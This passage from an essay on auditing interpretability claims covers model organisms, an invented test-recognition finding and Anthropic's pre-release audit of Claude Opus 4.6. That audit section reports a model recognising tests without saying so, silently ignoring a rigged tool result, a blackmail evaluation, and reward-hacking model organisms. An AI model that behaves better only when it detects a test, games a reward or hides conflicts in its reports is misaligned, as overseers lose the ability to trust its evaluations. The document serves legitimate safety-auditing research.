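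The comparison is fairly good because each organism has the same rule in both versions. It does not prove that damage hides a rule from the logit lens, since retraining changed other things too. The result also concerns only one of the nine tools that Wang and colleagues ran, although it remained significant after correction for nine tests.

A similar pattern appeared in 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit-lens score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.58 with the naturalness of reasoning. With only 19 organisms, a correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The organisms also have only three quirks among them, so they provide less independent evidence than 19 unrelated organisms would.

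Realistic organisms may not always be harder to read. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to make biased medical decisions based on a patient's gender, age or race. Among the race organisms, a method related to the logit lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among the gender organisms, it revealed less in those with better chat quality (−0.40). An auditor therefore can't adjust the success rate on damaged organisms by a standard amount.

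One way to reduce the damage is to average the organism's weights with the original model's:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_organism

Setting q = 1 gives the organism, and q = 0 gives the original model. For one organism with the age bias, Wang and colleagues could lower q to 0.8 without weakening the bias, and medical accuracy and natural reasoning recovered as q fell. At 0.6 or below, the bias was too weak to meet their standard. Because changing q takes no further training, researchers can easily make a series of organisms and see how a method's success changes as the behaviour weakens.

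Wang and colleagues also advise against routinely mixing in chat data as a precaution. Mixing made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons, often because the model picked up the chat data's formatting. Their medical organisms had almost no readable traces before mixing, so there was little to remove. Mixing might still help an organism that has such traces.

### How much a score depends on the agent

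Many of these scores come from language models that investigate an organism, guess its behaviour and grade the guesses. The same agent can reach a different conclusion if rerun on the same organism, so one successful audit is weak evidence that a method works. Minder and colleagues averaged five runs per organism, and Wang and colleagues ran three. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point on a five-point scale, the average of three runs has a standard error of 0.58 points, and the average of five has a standard error of 0.45.

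As with prompts and training runs, repeating only the last step does not reduce noise from the earlier steps. For steering, Szablewski and colleagues generated 16 batches of text from each organism, showed each batch to five investigators, and had three graders mark every guess. If the text, the investigators and the graders each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of 0.14. With a single batch of text, the standard error would stay above 0.5 no matter how many investigators and graders took part.

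The activation-oracle scores are less certain than their error bars imply. Szablewski and colleagues ran the investigator 120 times at each layer and usually judged every guess in two ways. If those 240 verdicts were independent, a score of 50 per cent would have a 95 per cent interval of about ±6 points. But all the guesses came from activations on the same 20 prompts. If each prompt in effect counted only once, the interval would be about ±20 points. The right figure is probably in between. Szablewski and colleagues note this dependence, and also that their intervals don't account for choosing the better of two layers for each organism.

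The conclusion can stay the same when a different agent is used. Minder and colleagues repeated their evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-5 and with several graders, and found no clear difference between the agents or between the graders. Access to the difference vectors still had the largest effect.

However, a better tool does not always help an agent. In the medical audits, where agents could also question the organism and read its reasoning, all three interpretability tools helped them find the race bias, but steering the organism towards honesty lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21 points. How often an organism mentioned its bias in its written reasoning strongly predicted whether an agent without the tools would find it, with a correlation of 0.79. A study that credits an interpretability tool with finding a bias therefore needs to show that the agent would have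 missed the bias by reading the replies alone.

### Which findings should carry over?

Some findings are likely to hold across model families because most language models train on large amounts of similar web text, use closely related architectures, and learn to predict the next token. A mechanism that directly helps with that prediction should tend to recur, as induction heads do.

The traces of narrow fine-tuning fit this argument well. A constant shift helps any model whose training examples all share a topic, and Minder and colleagues found such shifts in all three model families they tested, in model organisms that also differed in size and kind of training. Arditi and colleagues also found refusal directions in all 13 chat models they studied. Both groups computed the direction separately in each model and claimed only that a direction with a certain effect exists.

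Quantitative claims have carried over less well. Minder and colleagues mixed web text into the training documents to see how much it reduced the traces. In Llama-3.2-1B, one part web text to ten parts training documents reduced the traces to baseline. In Qwen3-1.7B, some relevant tokens remained even when web text made up two thirds of the data. Overfitting to a shared topic explains why both models had traces, but it does not predict how much other text is needed to remove them.

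The evidence is weakest that rankings of training methods or interpretability tools carry over to other models. Shared data and architecture give little reason to expect that in every model DPO will hide a quirk better than training on transcripts does, or that steering will beat the logit lens. Szablewski and colleagues found that such rankings changed with the quirk, the source of the examples and sometimes the base model. The low scores of the integrated organisms were more consistent, but they come from two small models and one stage of training. Nobody in these studies planted a behaviour during pretraining, which is when a released model might have acquired the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

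## In what order should an auditor run the checks?

An auditor who stops at the first failure can save a lot of compute by running the checks in the right order. Suppose one check takes 1 unit of compute and 30 per cent of findings fail it, while another takes 100 units and half of findings fail it. If the failures are independent, running the smaller check first takes 1 + 0.7 × 100 = 71 units on average, while running the larger one first takes 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 100.5. In general, the order that uses the least compute starts with the check that has the lowest ratio of compute to chance of failure.

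Some checks also have to come early because later results mean little without them. An effect may be stable under a bootstrap even though a random direction would have had the same effect. A comparison with another training run may find nothing because the method can't detect the effect even when it is present.

The figures below show roughly how much work each check takes for a finding about one direction, as a multiple of the work the original measurement took. Sibling runs are training runs that use the same recipe with different seeds.

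| Step | Rough cost | What counts as failure | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and its scope | Reading time | No possible result would contradict the claim | Ask the researchers to restate it, or stop |
| 2. Fix the checkpoint, precision, code and data, and rerun unchanged | 1 | The result falls outside a margin set beforehand | Look for the cause, and stop if nobody finds it |
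| 3. Run negative and positive controls | 20 to 200 | The finding doesn't beat its null, or a known case doesn't | Change the method if the known case fails; otherwise stop |
| 4. Resample the prompts and retrain any trained tool | 10 to 200, far more with an SAE | The plausible range includes effects too small to matter | Add prompts, or drop the unstable part of the claim |
| 5. Vary the analysis | 10 to 1,000 | Too few defensible analyses agree | Claim only what they share |
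| 6. Test the cause and its rivals on held-out prompts | Days of writing new prompts | The intervention has no specific effect, or a rival explanation predicts the results better | Drop the causal claim or change the label, and test the new version on fresh prompts |
| 7. Compare sibling runs | One or more training runs | The effect is missing in some runs | Limit the claim to the checkpoint |
| 8. Compare other recipes and families | Little with open models, a training run otherwise | The effect is missing in some models | Name the models that have it |

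The order would be slightly different if it depended only on how much computing each check takes. Controls can take more computing than resampling, but an auditor can start with 19 random directions and add more only if the finding beats them all. Testing open models from other families usually takes less computing than training a sibling, but it comes last because a failure in another family is hard to interpret until the auditor knows how much sibling runs differ.

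If a finding fails step 2 or 3 and the auditor can't fix the problem, the audit of that finding ends. Failures at later steps usually only narrow what the auditor may claim about it.

### An invented finding, from the claim to the controls

Suppose researchers study a company's chat model and report a direction at layer 20 that they say shows when the model recognises it is being tested. The direction separates safety-test prompts from ordinary users' prompts with a score of 0.91, meaning that a random test prompt has a 91 per cent chance of lying further along it than a random ordinary prompt. Random guessing would score 0.5. Ablating the direction raises the share of harmful requests that the model answers from 6 to 21 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model behaves better because it recognises tests, and that other models trained the same way will do the same.

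**Step 1.** This finding contains four claims: the direction separates the two sets of prompts, it affects behaviour, it represents the recognition of a test, and it will recur in other training runs. The auditor writes down what would count against each one, and decides that an effect below 5 percentage points is too small to matter. The auditor can also use the six-level scale in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which grades claims about a feature from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the model's computation. After this step the auditor may write only: "The researchers claim that this direction signals recognition of a test."

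**Step 2.** The auditor records the checkpoint, code version, prompts, sampling settings, hardware and numerical precision. Precision matters because companies often serve a model with its weights rounded to fewer bits. The auditor then reruns the researchers' code and gets the same separation and a rise of 14 points instead of 15, within the 3-point margin set beforehand. At the precision the company uses for its customers, the rise is 13 points. The auditor may now write that "we reran the researchers' code on this checkpoint and got their result."

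**Step 3.** The auditor ablates 199 random directions with matching covariance. Ninety-five per cent of them raise harmful replies by 4 points or less and none by as much as 14, so p = 1/200, or 0.005. The separation score is 0.72 in a network with random weights, so the words of the prompts explain part, but not all, of the original 0.91. As a positive control, the auditor ablates the model's refusal direction, which is already well established in this checkpoint, and harmful replies rise by 55 points. The auditor can now claim that, in this checkpoint, ablating this direction increases harmful replies more than ablating comparable random directions does.

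### Resampling and other analyses

In step 4, the bootstrap on 300 harmful requests gives a 95 per cent interval of 9 to 19 points, entirely above the minimum of 5. Directions computed from two halves of the prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.94. The auditor can then add that the effect repeats on new samples of the same kinds of prompt.

**Step 5.** The auditor tries every combination of three layers, two token positions and three ways of judging replies, and repeats the controls for each of the 18 analyses. The rise is at least 5 points in 16 of them (89 per cent), which is enough to pass the filability rule at a tolerance of 20 per cent. Both exceptions use the earliest of the three layers. The auditor may add, "The effect appears in 16 of the 18 analyses that we considered defensible."

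### Testing the cause and its rivals

**Step 6.** The researchers took their test prompts from published safety tests, which tend to be tidy and formal. The direction might therefore respond to exam-like wording rather than to the model's knowledge that it is being tested. To separate these explanations, the auditor writes 400 new prompts in four equal groups. Half the prompts have exam-like wording and half are conversational. Within each half, the system prompt tells the model that this is a test in one group and that a real user is asking in the other. The table shows each group's average position along the direction, in standard deviations.

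| Wording | Told that it is a test | Told that a user is asking |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-like | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Conversational | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Changing the wording moves the average by 1.5, while the statement about testing moves it by only 0.2. The auditor also has to check that the model registered the statement. When asked afterwards, the model calls the prompt a test 88 per cent of the time if it was told so, and 14 per cent of the time otherwise. The label therefore fails, because the model registered the statement but this direction barely reflects it.

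The causal claim survives. On new harmful requests, ablation raises harmful replies by 13 points. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether such an effect is specific to the behaviour:

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / Σ |effect on each behaviour tested|

where the sum includes the target. Ablation also lowers accuracy by 2 points on maths questions and by 1 point on factual ones, so specificity is 13/(13 + 2 + 1), or about 0.81. This number depends on which other behaviours the auditor includes, so the report should list them.

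The auditor now has a new claim, that the direction responds to exam-like wording. This claim came from the first 400 prompts, so testing it requires new ones. On another 400, changing the wording moves the average by 1.4. The auditor can now write, "In this checkpoint, this direction responds mainly to exam-like wording, and removing it makes the model answer more harmful requests." They can't write that the direction shows the model knows about the test. They also can't write that the model doesn't know, because its answers afterwards suggest that it does.

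### Other runs and other models

**Step 7.** The company supplies checkpoints from four sibling runs. The auditor recomputes the direction in each, repeats the controls, and finds rises of 9, 11, 12 and 15 points. The auditor doesn't count the original run, because the researchers discovered the effect there. Even with four successes out of four, the effect might appear in as few as 47 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence. The auditor may therefore write "The effect appeared in all four further runs that we tested", but not "Models trained this way have this direction".

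**Step 8.** In two open chat models from other families, the same procedure finds directions whose ablation raises the rate of harmful replies by 8 and 10 points. The auditor may name these two models and write that the procedure found similar directions in them. Two more families are too few to support a claim about language models in general.

Many of the thresholds in these steps are conventions, including the 5 per cent significance level, the cosine similarity of 0.7 at which two features count as the same, and the requirement that 80 per cent of analyses agree. Barez and colleagues admit that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need calibration. Other limits, such as the smallest p-value that 199 random directions allow and the 47 per cent from four runs, follow from arithmetic once the auditor has chosen a confidence level. Fixing the conventions before seeing the results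 matters more than their exact values. The auditor should report the numbers as well as the verdict, since 79 per cent agreement is hardly worse than 81 per cent.

### When there is only one checkpoint

An auditor usually has one deployed model and no siblings. If the claim is about that model, the auditor can stop after step 6, because today's users aren't affected by whether another run would have produced the same direction. A claim about the recipe needs sibling runs, and a claim about the company's next model needs more than that, because the data and procedure will probably change too. It often takes less work to wait for the next model and repeat steps 2 to 4 on it, plus step 6 if the claim includes a label.

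Several partial substitutes for sibling runs are available:

- **Intermediate checkpoints.** These are versions that the developer saved during the same training run. They show when an effect appeared and whether it lasted, but ten of them still amount to one run. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite evidence that intermediate checkpoints predict how much a final model will memorise better than smaller, fully trained models do.
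- **Reseeded fine-tunes.** The developer repeats the fine-tuning from the same base model with new seeds, which leaves out any variation from pretraining.
- **Forked runs.** The developer takes an intermediate checkpoint and continues training it several times, with the remaining data in different orders. Four forks from a point 80 per cent of the way through cost about 0.8 of a full run. They share everything the model learned before the fork. Even a fork at 1 per cent of training would inherit the previous-token heads in the Pythia models.
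- **Open models.** Anyone can test these, which makes them the best source of independent replication, although a failure has no clear cause.

Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds treats the details of each run as noise, which is already a decision about what needs explaining. Those details may be what matters to an auditor of one deployed model, because a dangerous mechanism that appears in only one run out of ten is still a danger if the company released that run.

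### What outside evaluators can now see

Most outsiders have been unable to get past step 1 on closed models. In late 2026 two companies began giving selected evaluators more access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave six people from METR access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

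The architecture exclusion could matter a great deal for interpretability, because an auditor who cannot learn or publish which layer or head a finding concerns can't give others what they need to check it. However, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own conditions for outside evaluation include enough access to see how it trained its models.

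OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on the evaluation, the four would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training runs and publish what it finds, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), may publicly explain the limits on their work.

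Critics consider this access too narrow. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons including intellectual property, and that Transluce can use only models approved beforehand. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

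With access to intermediate checkpoints, evaluators could use one of the partial substitutes for step 7. None of these reports mentions sibling runs or the computing power to train them.

### A real case: the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release shows how far a company can check its own findings, and how little of that an outsider can repeat. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the main tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and the other turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the average of

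‖h − ĥ‖²

so the explanation has to carry information about the activation. Nothing in this objective requires the explanation to be true. The explanations often contain false details about the text the model has read, although their general themes are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used the NLA mainly to suggest hypotheses, then checked these with other methods.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and explanations of its activations described the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began. It still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but not the answers, and they later found such examples. Correctly predicting what is in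 the training data is stronger evidence than a second reading of the activations. Training the model without those examples would directly test whether they caused the behavior.

In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how SAE features affect an output. The graphs also showed that the model computed the answer early and relied on it more than on the tool's result.

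In the audit, the researchers also checked whether the model recognises tests without saying so, which is similar to the invented finding. For each transcript, they took NLA explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's replies and counted the transcript as "aware" if an automatic grader flagged any of them. By this measure, 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions (4 per cent) were aware, and the researchers treated that rate as the noise floor. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

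With only 50 transcripts, however, the true noise floor could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so an evaluation with a rate of 6 per cent is not clearly above it, though one at 40 per cent would be. Counting a transcript as aware when any of its 50 tokens is flagged also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flags one explanation in a thousand, independently, about 5 per cent of transcripts will be wrongly counted as aware.

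Two manipulations supported the result. Steering the model towards the idea of being in a test raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tried, although some differences were within the noise. Neither manipulation fully separates a belief about testing from recognition of a test's format. Realistic rewriting changes the format too, and steering may put the idea of a test directly into the activations that the NLA reads. The grader was designed to ignore explanations that only described a format, which helps, and two researchers agreed with it on 97 per cent of 186 explanations. It is fairly safe to conclude that the model's activations often contain information that marks a prompt as a test, even when its replies don't mention this. Fraser-Taliente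 and colleagues say that the measure shows only relative differences, not how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

A low reading is weaker evidence than a high one. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA measure found less awareness than the model openly expressed, probably because it covered only 50 tokens and missed the relevant part of long replies. An NLA can also miss a motive because of the layer it reads. As a positive control, the researchers studied a model organism trained to exploit known errors in how a reward model scores replies. An NLA just before the middle layer revealed this motive, but NLAs two thirds of the way through the model did not. The Opus 4.6 NLA in their quantitative evaluations was also two thirds of the way through, so it might miss a motive of this kind.

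Outsiders cannot repeat most of this because Anthropic has not released the weights of Opus 4.6 or an NLA for it, and the key evidence on language switching is in private training data. Outsiders could test whether the model, when asked for an odd number, gives an even one if its instructions say that even numbers earn a reward. Within Anthropic it almost always did, and editing the NLA's explanation of the reward changed this. The behaviour depended on sampling settings and small numerical differences, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. By the rule for step 2, the finding holds only under the original settings.

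Outsiders can test the method because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for open models. The main training stage for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took 1.5 days on 16 high-end GPUs. Success on open models would make the method more credible but wouldn't confirm the findings about Opus 4.6. Evaluators with METR's level of access might be able to check those findings if Anthropic lets them use the NLA and the training data.

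### What the report on a finding should contain

Better reporting would make all these checks take less work. In their May 2026 position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu ask researchers to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

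The invented finding is a causal claim, tested by comparing replies to the same prompts with and without the ablation. This comparison assumes that the ablation doesn't cause general damage, that no other component compensates, and that the judge recognises harmful replies. The random directions and the maths questions test the first assumption. If another component compensates, the direction's normal contribution may be larger than 13 points.

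Of the ten papers that Lin and Liu checked, six discussed their assumptions in part and four not at all. None included a test that could have refuted its causal claim, although three reported some sensitivity analysis. Five papers treated a good score on a metric as if it established the cause, and three more did so in part. The other two did not, and they were mainly critiques of existing methods.

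The second check, of 30 papers, is weaker evidence because the two people who did it saw only abstracts and metadata and often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26). Readers need to know a paper's assumptions however many papers omit them, so the proposal doesn't depend on these counts.

With disclosure, an auditor knows what to test, but someone still has to run the tests and publish the results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuous review after publication. Researchers would post replications, failures and small extensions on a shared platform, and gradually turn good practice into guidelines. The system would also trace which experiments and earlier claims each conclusion depends on. If someone showed that a widely used SAE had unstable features, auditors could find every conclusion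 that relied on it.

Their motivating case is two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right but had used methods that were hard to compare. A shared record might have exposed the difference sooner, but such a platform needs many volunteers and works best for open models. Disclosure needs only the original researchers, so Anthropic could apply it to Opus 4.6 without releasing anything.

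Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and that warning applies equally to the eight steps here. The steps also don't check whether an explanation helps people, which Barez and colleagues include in their framework. To test this, researchers could ask people to predict the model's replies with and without the explanation and compare their accuracy.

### Is there time for all this before a release?

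A company that plans to release a model in two weeks can't train four sibling models, and may not have time to write hundreds of careful prompts. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation under their framework may require too many resources for large studies. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after a security incident in July 2026 had six days on site in total, and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

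The usual advice is to check more when the stakes are higher. If a finding only suggests where to look next, steps 1 to 3 are enough. If a company cites it as evidence that a model is safe, it should pass steps 1 to 6. If the company wants to remove another safeguard because of it, an outside team should repeat those steps, and step 7 is also needed if the argument covers future models. Suppose a week's delay does 1 unit of harm and a wrong release does 200. Another week of checking is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 200 chance of preventing a wrong release.

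This reply is reasonable, but the company usually estimates the stakes, and it has a reason to estimate them low when a deadline is close. Agreeing on the level of checking before anyone sees the finding reduces this problem. Companies can also write the control prompts and code in advance and try them on intermediate checkpoints, so only the final run remains when the release model is ready. If time still runs out after step 3, the auditor can report the claim that step 3 supports, and the company has to decide without a stronger one.
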